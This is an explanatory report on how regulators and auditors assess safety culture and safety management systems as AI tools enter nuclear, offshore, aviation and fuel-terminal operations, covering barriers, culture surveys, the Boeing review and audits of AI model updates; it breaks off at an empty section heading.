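# Assessing safety culture and safety management systems in AI-enabled critical operations

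## Where AI enters hazardous operations and what assessors look at

Nuclear plants, offshore oil and gas installations, chemical works and air traffic control centres are hazardous operations. Serious failures are rare, but a single one can kill many people. Regulators, auditors and the operating companies assess whether these operations are safe enough to run. They look at equipment, written procedures, what staff do and what staff believe, and they disagree about which of these is the best evidence of safety. They now also have to look at artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that learns patterns from data rather than following rules written by an engineer. Operators use AI to search records and monitor machinery, some are preparing to let it advise staff, and in a few experiments it operates the controls.

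Assessors mainly want to prevent major accidents, which are sudden events such as fires, explosions or large releases that can kill several people or do serious environmental or financial damage. A large company has enough everyday injuries in a year, such as slips and cut hands, to count them and see fairly quickly whether better boots or handrails helped. A major accident usually needs several things to go wrong together, such as a faulty gauge, an unanswered alarm and a valve that sticks. Most sites never have one, so counting major accidents gives almost no indication of how close a site is to its first.

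A low injury count does not show that a site is safe from major accidents. In 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The company had taken its good personal injury record as a sign that the process was under control too. Most disagreements about method arise because assessors have to judge the chance of an accident that has probably never happened at the site, using only indirect evidence.

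### Five kinds of system

AI can matter for major accidents even where it cannot shut something down or open a valve. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates offshore safety in Norway, commissioned a survey from the assurance company DNV. The survey, *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen et al., 2024), groups five kinds of system under the heading "safety-related systems". The table lists each kind with an illustrative AI use.

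| Kind of system | What it does | An AI use that could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Brings the process to a safe state when something goes wrong | Software that recognises a gas leak on camera and triggers a shutdown that today only a person can trigger |
| Control and monitoring | Holds pressure, flow or position where staff want it | Software that adjusts pumps and valves to keep the pressure in a well steady during drilling |
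| Advisory | Recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person | Software that suggests settings for higher output within the permitted limits |
| Planning | Sets the order and timing of work | Software that ranks maintenance jobs by urgency |
| Condition monitoring | Follows the health of equipment | Software that picks up a worn bearing from a pump's vibration |

These systems are grouped together because wrong information from almost any of them can lead someone to make a wrong operational decision, and so to an accident. For example, software that keeps lowering the priority of a valve inspection doesn't control the process directly, but the valve may still stick when it is needed. Markussen and colleagues also saw the line between advice and control blurring, because companies increasingly base decisions on software analysis of large amounts of data. As a result, systems that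 used to be only advisory have become more critical.

AI was expected to enter the Norwegian petroleum industry in stages, starting with work on documents and computer code. Advisory uses would come next, such as predictive maintenance (repairing equipment when data suggest that it is about to fail). Control of lifting, drilling and wells would take longer. Systems that act on their own would start in underwater vehicles and drones, where they could do little damage. Safety functions would come last, because the standards for safety software set very strict rules for development and testing, and anyone who wanted to use AI there would face a heavy burden of proof.

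Control software faces looser rules than safety functions because a separate safety function is expected to catch its mistakes. The threshold for using AI may therefore be lower in control, even though a control system acts on the process continuously. This is reasonable as long as the safety function can detect problems without relying on the control software. DNV expected the use of AI to be limited by cases where it can't.

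### How far deployment has gone

The US nuclear industry has so far followed much the same order. Most plants have adopted AI to help with documents. In October 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had received an offer that year to integrate AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. The word "operations" is misleading here, because the magazine also reported that the language models concerned "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces much of the article.

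Nuclear plants produce a great many documents because they must show that they comply with regulations and record how they respond to every potential problem, from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault. The people who remember how a colleague fixed something twenty years ago are retiring. Nuclearn, a start-up with more than 65 US partners, sells AI that helps plants search their records and file government paperwork faster. Its co-founder Jerrold Vincent accepts "ChatGPT for nuclear" as a rough description.

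The other main product is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 together with industry bodies. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), NIVA began with two tools. One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other finds records of past events by meaning, so engineers don't have to guess which words a colleague used. Both use a search engine that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Plants tried the assistants for six months before the launch, including plants run by Constellation Energy, which has 21 reactors. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said the aim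 was to help workers do more and never to replace them.

This is fast for a cautious industry, since Atomic Canyon had announced its first installation at a plant, Diablo Canyon in California, only in November 2024. But an offer to a whole fleet is weak evidence of daily use, and the number of partners or reactors doesn't measure how often the answers are right.

Some nuclear AI deals with the reactor itself. In *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*, Nuclear News noted a 2025 International Atomic Energy Agency award for software that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors. These limits cap how hard a plant may drive its fuel. Blue Wave AI Labs developed the software with Constellation and Southern Nuclear. Its forecasts could inform planning or advice, but people would still have to make any changes in the plant.

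Assessors can usefully distinguish AI tools by what happens between the software's output and its effect on the plant. A search tool retrieves a record, and a person can read the original before deciding what to do. An advisory tool, or decision support system, diagnoses the present situation or recommends an action. A person still decides, but may have only three minutes to check the output while an alarm sounds. In a control system, the output directly moves a valve or a rod.

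AI search tools can lead to advisory ones, since an engineer who asks how another plant fixed the same pump fault is close to asking for advice. Atomic Canyon was already developing a troubleshooting assistant when it launched NIVA. In October 2026, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, which makes control-room simulators, announced that they would work together. According to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, Nuclearn plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators, along with tools that flag early signs of equipment or procedures drifting from normal. No plant has yet reported using them.

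IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese account of the IEEE Spectrum article, reports that Lauderdale does not expect AI to make decisions about running a plant in the short or long term, given the regulation and the risk. That is compatible with Nuclearn's plans, since an operator with decision support still makes the decision. It leaves open how much the operator is still deciding once the software has recommended an answer.

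### The reactor test at Purdue

In July 2026 a research team adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, automatically and in real time from another state. Readers of headlines about remote and autonomous control could easily assume that an AI ran the reactor, so the details of what the team did are important.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the test's two stages. The first used a digital control loop, which measures the reactor's power, compares it with the target and moves a control rod to close the gap. The remote adjustment worked in this stage, without AI. In the second stage, the team added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. The model ran inside software that simulates the reactor's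 physics.

The task was also undemanding. Computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia worked together to move one auxiliary rod and smooth out small fluctuations in power. Nobody at the reactor had to move a rod by hand. PUR-1's own safety systems stayed in place throughout and could overrule anything the new system did. In DNV's terms, the AI entered a control system but not the safety system. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the same two stages. Neither account gives figures for how closely each stage controlled the power, so it is unclear whether the learning model did any better than the ordinary loop. The team also did not report testing it on an emergency.

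A related Purdue project shows how engineers try to limit what such a system can do. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, described it to a programme review in March. Machine learning first identifies the reactor's state, such as starting up or running at constant power. Fixed rules then narrow the list of actions open to the system. A second model forecasts the effect of each remaining action. Actions that would break a safety limit are excluded, and a scoring system picks the best of the rest. The learned parts can therefore choose only from actions that people have specified. Chatzidakis also pointed out that AI meant to recognise abnormal events needs examples of them, which can be scarce, and this difficulty affects far more than this reactor.

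PUR-1 is an unusual place to try this because it was the first US reactor licensed to run on fully digital instruments and controls. It also has a digital twin, a computer model that exchanges data with the real reactor in both directions. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a "digital shadow", which only receives data. One-way flow is typical of nuclear facilities that isolate their networks against attack. Software at the receiving end can monitor and advise but cannot operate equipment. The paper found that most work on nuclear twins was still conceptual, fragmented or confined to test settings outside nuclear power, and that only a few twins had been validated in operating reactors.

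### What assessors look at: the case of a storage tank

The terms assessors use are easiest to learn from a simple example. At a fuel terminal, a pipeline is filling a tank with petrol. If the flow does not stop in time, the tank overflows and petrol vapour spreads along the ground, where a spark can ignite it. A gauge measures the level and feeds a screen and an alarm in the control room. A separate switch near the top of the tank automatically closes the inlet valve if the petrol gets that high. The terminal has also bought an AI tool that reads the gauge, forecasts when the tank will be full and advises the operator when to divert the flow.

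A **barrier** is a measure that prevents a hazardous event or limits its consequences. The switch and its valve form one barrier. The wall around the tank is another, which holds the spilt petrol if the first barrier fails. Assessors often use a diagram called a bow-tie, with preventive barriers on one side of the event and barriers that limit its consequences on the other. The parts a barrier needs, including people, are its **barrier elements**. If the operator is supposed to close the valve when the alarm sounds, the alarm, the act of closing the valve and the trained operator are all elements.

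If the gauge sticks at 80 per cent, the screen is wrong, the alarm stays silent and the AI tool, which reads the same gauge, forecasts another hour of filling. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once. An operator who checks the AI's forecast against the screen will find that they agree. The switch still works because it has its own sensor.

A **success path** is a combination of equipment, software and human actions that is sufficient for a barrier to work. One path to stopping the flow runs through a correct gauge, a working alarm, an operator who notices and a valve that closes. Another runs through the switch and the valve. Writing out the paths shows that both depend on the same valve, a fact that a list of protections can hide. If the valve jams, the terminal cannot stop the flow at the tank, however good its sensors are.

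The **safety management system**, or SMS, is the set of documented policies, duties and routines by which an organisation finds, controls and reviews its risks. At the terminal, it specifies who tests the switch, how often, and what happens when a test is overdue. It should also specify who checks the AI tool. If the pipeline starts to deliver faster than it ever did in the tool's training data, the forecasts may lose accuracy, which engineers call model drift. Unless someone is assigned to check for drift, the operator on shift may be the first to notice it.

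**Safety culture** means the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. Suppose the AI tool forecasts forty minutes of filling time, but the operator thinks the level has not moved for a while. The written procedure requires her to stop the delivery, but stopping will cost money and may prove unnecessary. Whether she stops depends a good deal on how the organisation treated the last person who stopped a delivery without needing to.

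**Safety climate** is what staff say about safety at a given time, usually in a questionnaire. A typical question might be whether they feel free to halt a transfer when in doubt. Their answers could shift within a week if a manager publicly thanked the operator who halted one, or publicly complained about the cost, even if staff habits had hardly changed. Climate is much easier to measure than culture, so assessors often use it as a guide to culture, though how good a guide it is remains disputed.

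Any competent assessor would want to know all of this about the terminal, but assessors differ over what would satisfy them. Some think safety depends on shared culture, some on a management system that auditors have checked, and some on independent barriers. Others would start by asking what must go right for the petrol to stay in the tank, or how the operator, the AI tool and the organisation affect each other. Many assessors combine these views. Their arguments are about four questions: whether culture and audit scores predict accidents, whether AI support makes control-room operators safer, whether people can oversee safety functions that act without them, and whether evidence from other industries applies to AI.

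## The view that safety rests on shared culture

Some assessors look first at what people in an organisation take for granted about safety. They accept that rules and equipment matter, but think that whether people follow the rules and maintain the equipment depends on shared habits. An operator at a fuel terminal, for example, will probably let a doubtful delivery continue if stopping one usually leads to an awkward talk with the manager. An auditor would not find this problem by reading the terminal's procedure.

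The argument for this view starts from an imbalance between production and safety. The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, part of a study of the US offshore oil and gas industry, describes production as an acute problem and safety as a chronic one. A late delivery brings a complaint the same day, but a skipped valve test usually has no visible consequence, so the person who skipped it comes to believe that skipping is harmless. Nobody can count the accidents that the tests prevented. After a few years a crew may be putting production first without anyone having decided to. Managers can encourage this by acting on safety complaints only when the schedule allows, because workers will conclude that safety ranks low, whatever the official policy is.

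Writing more rules does little about this and may make it worse. The National Academies cite research on rules that nobody respects or enforces, and on rules that give people a false sense of invulnerability. Too much emphasis on compliance can also discourage the front-line staff who are best at noticing that something looks odd. When something happens that the procedures don't cover, people have only their habits to rely on.

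European air traffic control came to this view after two collisions between aircraft, one on a runway at Milan Linate in 2001 and one in mid-air over Überlingen in 2002. *The Future Impact of Digital Assistants on Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2023) reports that the industry had previously thought training, good design, standard procedures and a safety management system were enough. Afterwards it came to see the management system as providing the processes and culture as providing the motivation to make them work. The accidents show that an industry with careful procedures can still have collisions. They are weaker evidence that culture was the missing part, since the procedures themselves may have been poor.

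### From Chernobyl to three levels of culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reviewed the accident and, in its report, called for a "nuclear safety culture" at every operating nuclear power plant (van Nunen, Reniers and Ponnet, 2022, *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach*). INSAG expanded on the idea in 1988, but the IAEA later acknowledged that these first reports had left the term's meaning open and that guidance on assessing a culture was lacking.

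*Safety Culture* (INSAG-4; IAEA, 1991) defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority. It set out what this requires of policymakers, managers and individual staff, and listed indicators for assessors to look for. It asked for tangible evidence from governments and supporting organisations as well as from plant operators, so a regulator's own culture could be assessed too.

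Attitudes are hard to see, and most assessors who try rely on the work of Edgar Schein, an American social psychologist. Schein divided the culture of any organisation into three levels:

- **Artefacts** are what a visitor can see or hear, such as the layout of a control room, the forms people fill in and how they talk at a shift handover.
- **Espoused beliefs and values** are what people say they believe. A poster at the terminal that reads "anyone can stop a transfer" belongs here.
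- **Basic underlying assumptions** are beliefs so familiar that nobody states them, for instance that a good operator keeps the petrol moving.

A group learns its assumptions by solving problems, so they have usually worked for it in the past. This makes them hard to change with a poster or a speech, and an assessor can't simply ask about them. Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advises looking for places where behaviour conflicts with stated values and then finding out what drives the behaviour. For example, an assessor could start by finding out why nobody has ever stopped a transfer, even though a stop-work poster has been up for six years.

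A large organisation rarely has a single culture. The National Academies note that the contractors who work on an oil rig may shape its culture more than the oil company that hired them. Senior executives also tend to rate their company's safety culture higher than middle managers and front-line staff do. A company-wide average rating can therefore be high even when one crew is afraid to speak up.

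The idea has serious critics. Van Nunen and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree on what safety culture is, and that people often blame "the safety culture" when a company has frequent accidents. That reasoning is circular if the accidents are also the only evidence that the culture was poor. An assessor can avoid this by describing the culture before any accidents happen. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex systems will produce accidents whatever their staff believe. Others doubt that managers can change a culture at will, or worry that culture programmes shift the blame for unsafe plants onto workers. Pooled studies link better safety culture scores to fewer accidents, though researchers dispute how well the scores predict them.

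### How assessors study a culture

The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance* compares the main methods and finds no single best one.

Most assessments begin with a questionnaire. Staff anonymously rate their agreement with statements such as "voicing concerns about safety is encouraged", and the assessor compares the averages across departments, ranks and years. This is a quick and cheap way to measure safety climate. The results can mislead because people read the same statement differently, and because a crew of six may not believe that its answers are anonymous. A neutral answer can mean that the person is unsure, that the statement doesn't fit the job, or that the person would rather not say. Perhaps the most common mistake is that managers decide the scores are good enough and stop there.

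Interviews and focus groups can reveal the reasons behind a score. An interviewer who hears that anyone may stop a job can ask who last did so and what happened next. Each conversation takes time, so assessors hear from fewer people, who may not be typical. In *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Key, Hu and colleagues (2023) also warn that unrelated matters can influence what people say. A dispute over pay, for example, could make a safety programme sound worse than it is. Where trust is low, the National Academies suggest holding focus groups with people of the same rank, since few will criticise a supervisor who is in the room.

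Observation shows what people do. An observer might check whether a crew follows the isolation procedure before opening a pump, or whether managers attend safety meetings. The observer needs to understand both the job and human behaviour, and Key and colleagues say that few people do. Observers can also get in the way of the work, and a crew may behave better than usual during a two-day visit.

Ethnography takes observation further. A researcher spends months with a crew, asks naive questions and gradually learns what its members mean by words like "safe" or "urgent". Of all the methods, it has the best chance of reaching Schein's third level. But it needs a highly skilled outsider and a lot of time, and the National Academies concede that its uncertain benefits can frustrate managers and regulators. A lone researcher may also misread the crew, with no colleague to challenge the interpretation.

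Documents show what the organisation did when nobody was assessing it. Maintenance backlogs, incident investigations and training records already exist, so collecting them takes little effort, but interpreting them takes expertise. Accident reports are rare and often contain little about underlying causes. Counts of reported hazards are easy to misread. Key and colleagues note that when a company introduces a good reporting system, a flood of reports typically follows, and the number may drop later as managers fix the problems. A falling count may therefore mean that problems are being fixed or that staff have given up reporting them.

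A maturity scale summarises evidence from the other methods. A widely used one, which draws on work by Ron Westrum and Patrick Hudson, runs from pathological through reactive, calculative and proactive to generative. At the calculative stage an organisation relies on rules, and at the generative stage it concentrates on learning. Assessors usually place an organisation on the scale after interviews, so doing this adds little work, and managers like having a next step to aim for. But the scale suggests that a culture improves steadily and as a whole, whereas Key and colleagues cite research in which employees' beliefs about safety strengthened, weakened and sometimes relapsed over short periods.

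Because the methods fail in different ways, it makes sense to combine them. Key and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with a focus group to find out what to ask. A questionnaire follows, then a review of incident reports, audits and other records, and then more focus groups to explore the results. The organisation acts on the findings and later repeats the assessment.

### The international and British models

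Assessors also need to decide which features of a culture to examine. The IAEA's Harmonized Safety Culture Model has ten traits: leadership responsibility, individual responsibility, communication, a questioning attitude, raising concerns, a respectful work environment, decision making, continuous learning, problem identification and resolution, and work planning. The definitions clarify the traits that sound vague. A questioning attitude, for example, means staying alert to assumptions and anomalies that could harm safety. Raising concerns means that staff feel free to do so without fear of retaliation.

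The FAA has adopted the model for its own workforce and for the companies it oversees. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026) searched the research literature from 2001 to 2025 for ways to strengthen each trait and found none for a questioning attitude or for decision making. This gap matters for any site that plans to introduce AI advice, because operators need those traits when the software presents wrong advice as certain. The most striking success in the review came from a railway programme that combined feedback between colleagues, repairs to safety problems and leadership training. Derailments and incidents fell by 81 per cent, though it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from a change in culture rather than from the repairs.

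Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) thought existing measures of safety culture were too weak and commissioned its own from Alliance Manchester Business School. *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023), written by the ONR inspector who commissioned the work, describes six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, immersion, accountability, challenge and reporting. "Immersion" covers whether staff feel valued or have mentally switched off. The researchers based the questions on interviews with staff and had people think aloud while reading them to find unclear wording. They tested the questionnaire on 952 people and then on 3,480, from 15 of the 17 organisations that run Britain's nuclear sites.

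On a scale from 1 to 5, challenge averaged 4.4 and accountability 3.44, the lowest of the six. The most useful result may be that staff gave their line managers 4.28 for behaving consistently with what they said about safety, but senior leaders only 3.40. Shaw considers all these scores high and a sign of the industry's high standards. They could also partly reflect decades of the industry teaching its staff which answers sound good.

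To check this against outside judgement, the researchers asked ONR inspectors to rate each organisation's safety performance. Organisations with high ratings scored better on all six dimensions than those with low ratings. This is better evidence than the other test, in which questionnaire scores predicted how the same employees rated their organisation's safety. But inspectors may pick up the same impressions as staff, and neither test compared scores with accidents. The three groups were also small, drawn from only 15 organisations. Shaw sensibly recommends using the questionnaire alongside interviews and other evidence.

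### The 2024 review of Boeing

The US Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes. According to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024), a panel had to examine Boeing's production system, safety management system and safety culture, along with safety processes at other manufacturers that hold the same kind of FAA authorisation. The authorisation lets a manufacturer's own employees do some of the regulator's certification work. These employees, known as unit members, must be able to tell their employer that an aircraft is not good enough.

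The panel's experts came from industry and government. Aviation News Online reports that they studied the period from 2009, when Boeing received its authorisation, to February 2024. They read company documents and conducted interviews, meetings and surveys at six Boeing locations. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that employees who check Boeing's aircraft doubted whether they could raise problems without retaliation, and that constant changes to safety training and procedures had confused staff. The Senate Commerce Committee highlighted the panel's finding that people across Boeing did not thoroughly understand the procedures of its safety management system. A company can evidently have a formal system that many of its staff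 are unsure how to use.

The most concrete finding concerned pay. Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), a summary of the panel's report, notes that opportunities remained, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. An engineer may read that the company welcomes concerns but also know that an annoyed manager can influence next year's salary. Schein told assessors to look for this kind of conflict. A questionnaire could have detected the fear of retaliation without explaining it, and a document review could have found the ranking system without showing that staff connected it with speaking up.

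The panel knew about the crashes when it began, which could have made it readier to see a weak culture. The finding about pay is less open to this objection, because anyone could have checked it before the crashes. Such a review cannot measure how much these weaknesses raised the chance of an accident.

The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, cut that to 90 days, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Seven were for the FAA and two for the FAA and Boeing together, so the assessment also covered the regulator, as INSAG-4 said it should.

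### What an AI assistant changes

Safety culture questionnaires cover colleagues, managers and procedures, and their designers had human colleagues in mind. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024) examines how the answers might change if one of those colleagues were an AI assistant. It uses the 48-statement questionnaire from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation where Barry Kirwan works. The most experienced of three specialists judged how the assistant might affect the answer to each statement. The other two reviewed the results independently, and then all three met to settle their differences.

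They had in mind assistants that could take the initiative and negotiate with a crew, which aviation did not yet have. They expected the largest effects on colleagues' commitment to safety, on how people handle risk, and on reporting and "just culture". In a just culture, managers do not punish honest mistakes but still act against gross negligence and deliberate violations. They expected the smallest effect on managers' commitment to safety.

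Blame is the hardest problem they found. Pilots who crash will look reckless if they rejected the assistant's advice and careless if they followed bad advice, which Kirwan calls a double bind. Pilots who fear this may follow the software whenever a situation is unclear, even against their own judgement. They may also leave things out of incident reports, since "I thought the AI might be right but trusted my own experience" would sound bad in court. The industry would then lose reports it could use to learn when the advice is wrong.

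An assistant that records what a crew saw and decided could help investigators and reveal procedures that nobody can follow in practice. But if managers can use the same recordings to check on individuals, staff will regard the assistant as an informer. Kirwan also worries that people may come to see safety as the machine's job. An assistant may have to balance safety against fuel, noise or cost, and its owners could adjust the balance without the crew knowing. However, an assessor may be able to look up at least part of this balance in the software's settings, whereas the priority that a human crew gives to production is an unspoken assumption.

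All this is a thought experiment by three people, and Kirwan calls it speculative. They found about as many possible benefits as threats, but the count doesn't show how large any of them would be. Early trials of simpler assistants, including one that uses cockpit lighting to calm a startled pilot, showed no sign of harm to safety culture, but they involved only small groups.

Some independent evidence supports the worry about blame. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, surveyed aviation professionals for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and accountability was among their main concerns. Their average acceptance of AI was 4.4 out of 7, Aerospace Testing International reports, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses described to them.

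A culture assessment at a plant that buys an AI tool normally covers only the plant. Kirwan (2023) argues that the safety culture of the tool's developers matters as well. An assessor who never visits the developer won't learn whether an engineer there could delay a release over a safety concern.

The sample questions below show how an assessor might adapt these methods to a site with an AI advisory tool. They do not come from a validated questionnaire. Each pairs something staff might say with an observation that would support it.

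| Question for staff | Observation that would confirm a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Can you reject the AI's advice without penalty? | Operators have rejected advice that later proved right, and their appraisals, shifts and pay show no sign of it. |
| Does anyone act when you report a mistake by the AI? | The assessor picks ten reports at random and can trace most of them to a correction or a written reply. |
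| Do you know how the AI balances output against safety? | Operators on a night shift describe the current setting correctly, and the change log shows who approved it and why. |
| Do you still check the AI when it has been right for months? | In an unannounced simulator exercise with a stuck gauge, operators consult a separate sensor before they follow the advice. |

The first question will often be the hardest to settle. If the log shows that nobody has rejected the AI's advice all year, the advice may have been excellent, or the operators may have decided that disagreeing wasn't worth the trouble. To find out which, the assessor would have to review some of the doubtful cases with the people who were on shift.

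## The view that safety rests on an audited management system

Some assessors prefer to rely on records rather than on what operators believe or are willing to say about an AI tool. At the fuel terminal, an auditor can find out who approved the last change to the forecasting tool, which test results that person saw, and whether anyone reviewed the change a month later. Auditors who read the same log should reach much the same answer, and the terminal can point to the entry if they get it wrong. There is no such way to settle a disagreement between researchers who have interviewed the same crew about its attitudes.

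These assessors also think that attitudes tend to follow formal arrangements. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) argues in *Culture follows structure* that hospital staff who keep quiet about problems are adapting rationally to the system they work in, and that their silence reveals little about their character. Boeing's unit members fit this account. Their managers could influence their pay, and Boeing could change that with a new rule, without first changing anyone's values. HSSIB credits compulsory safety management with large reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail, though researchers dispute how much such systems reduce accidents.

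### What a management system contains

The International Civil Aviation Organization divides a safety management system into four parts. Safety policy sets out what an organisation intends and names the senior people who answer for it. Risk management finds hazards and puts controls in place before anyone is hurt. Safety assurance checks that the controls work. Safety promotion covers training and how staff learn about risks.

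Chemical plants often work from a more detailed list. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety management standard has 14 elements: employee participation, process safety information, hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, contractors, pre-startup review, mechanical integrity, permits for hot work such as welding, management of change, incident investigation, emergency planning, compliance audits and trade secrets. A site must audit itself at least every three years and update its hazard analysis at least every five.

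The chemical list is easier to audit because it names the jobs. But its five-year update interval is too long for software that a supplier may retrain every month, so management of change has to cover changes to the model between scheduled updates.

### From requirement to finding

An auditor starts with a requirement, decides what evidence would show that the organisation meets it, and then compares the evidence with the requirement. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) did this in December 2025 at Vår Energi, an oil company that was introducing automated drilling, and reported the outcome in *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026). The audit was not explicitly about AI, but Elisabeth Lootz's presentation for the regulator, *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)* (2026), counts automated drilling among the industry's uses of AI.

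Under section 9 of Norway's Facilities Regulations, a company that wants to use new technology must first draw up criteria for developing, testing and using it, and then show that the technology can meet the safety rules.

The auditors interviewed three managers and used more than a hundred documents, including risk assessments, commissioning reports and training records. Vår Energi said that it followed DNV's recommended practice for qualifying technology, but when the auditors looked for the criteria which that practice describes, the company could show them only general goals. It had no qualification process of its own, and had used its ordinary procedure for managing changes for three systems that it knew needed qualifying. For two others, NOVOS and Drilltronics, it had relied on the suppliers' assessments and on good experience elsewhere in the industry.

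Havtil recorded a non-conformity, its term for a breach that the auditors can prove. If they suspect a breach but lack the information to prove it, they record an "improvement point". Havtil recorded two more non-conformities in the audit, one for missing analyses of NOVOS and Drilltronics and one for how the company handled non-conformities. In February 2026 Havtil ordered Vår Energi to draw up proper criteria before using the systems.

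### What to check when the system uses AI

Auditors in Norway can take requirements from Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter the regulator sent to operators, rig owners and onshore facilities on 21 May. Havtil had often met decision makers who knew little about how the regulations applied to AI. It replied that the regulations apply as they stand, because they set the level of safety without prescribing the equipment. The letter explains what each regulation means for AI.

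**Management of change** is the part of the system where a retrained model is most likely to escape review. The American chemical standard exempts a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump built to the same specification. A retrained model can look like one because it has the same name, screen and supplier, but it may behave differently in situations that nobody has tested. It is safer to treat every retraining as a change and to review it more strictly where the model's output can affect a major hazard.

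**Supplier control** determines whether the company hears about the retraining. Havtil requires companies to obtain technical documentation whether they buy, modify or build an AI system, and to make it available to the regulator. The documentation can cover the data that went into the model and how the developers trained, tested and validated it. An auditor should read the contract to check that the plant is entitled to test reports and notice of updates. If it is entitled to neither, the plant will struggle to meet the requirement even if its own staff are careful.

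**Staff competence** has to include handling emergencies. Havtil's requirement for training and drills extends to people who use AI, so a certificate from an online course on the software is weak evidence. A drill in which the tool gives bad advice would be better. The developers' competence matters too, and an auditor can ask whether any of them has taken part in a hazard analysis.

Drift monitoring counts as maintenance. Havtil expects a maintenance programme for the model and its data, much as a pump has one, to find and correct failures and biases as they develop. The evidence would be a measure of accuracy, a limit, a named person who acts when the model crosses that limit, and a record of what that person did. Equinor uses AI to watch more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026).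 Nobody can check that many inputs by eye. Lootz has found companies' plans for maintaining their models somewhat unclear.

Incident reporting needs a definition of what to report. A plant could, for example, require a report whenever wrong AI output led someone to take an unsafe action, or would have if a colleague had not stepped in. Without such a rule, an operator who catches a bad forecast will probably ignore it and carry on.

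### Technology qualification and ISO/IEC 42001

Qualification means gathering evidence, before a new technology is used, that it will do its job within stated limits. Norway's guidelines refer to the recommended practice DNV-RP-A203. A company following it specifies what the technology must do and under which conditions, works out which parts are new, identifies how those parts could fail, tests them, and compares the results with the specification. For the terminal's tool, a criterion might be that 99 per cent of forecasts come within five minutes of the true filling time. Havtil wants the tests to cover faults and accident situations as well as normal operation, so the terminal would also have to test the tool with a stuck gauge. The regulator also expects criteria for how people, the AI and the organisation perform together.

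Markussen and colleagues think DNV-RP-A203 alone is not enough for AI. DNV wrote it mainly for physical components, and it offers limited guidance on software. An AI system may also give different results when a tester repeats a test. And a new tool can change what the rest of the plant needs. If operators can no longer tell in time that something is wrong, a shutdown they used to trigger by hand may have to become automatic, with new sensors and logic. Qualifying advisory software could then lead to buying a more advanced safety system. DNV has since published a separate practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, which draws on a project that paid more attention to software and to the system as a whole.

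Researchers disagree about how many of the older safety methods still apply to AI. Marsden and Steyer (2025), in *AI and safety management*, argue that assurance techniques for conventional software do not apply to large neural networks, which are opaque, can vary their output and can keep learning. Markussen and colleagues regard an AI mistake as often a special case of a software fault, which existing strategies such as an independent shutdown can handle. Both views can be right, because a shutdown switch with its own sensor protects the tank even when the AI's forecast is wrong, but does not show that the forecast is reliable.

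ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. It requires a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews, and it lists controls for areas such as data, suppliers and event logs. These add AI-specific duties that an ordinary safety management system may lack. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for managing AI, but not that a particular model gives accurate forecasts. An auditor should also check that the certificate's scope includes the plant and not just an office at headquarters.

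Neither document sets limits for specific offshore uses. Torleif Husebø, who leads Havtil's work on process integrity, argues in its *AI requires a holistic perspective* that the regulations work well for AI but that the standards still need improvement. Companies are drafting common guidelines in a joint project, according to DNV's *Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries*. Until they agree, each company has to justify its own criteria.

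### An illustrative audit of a model update

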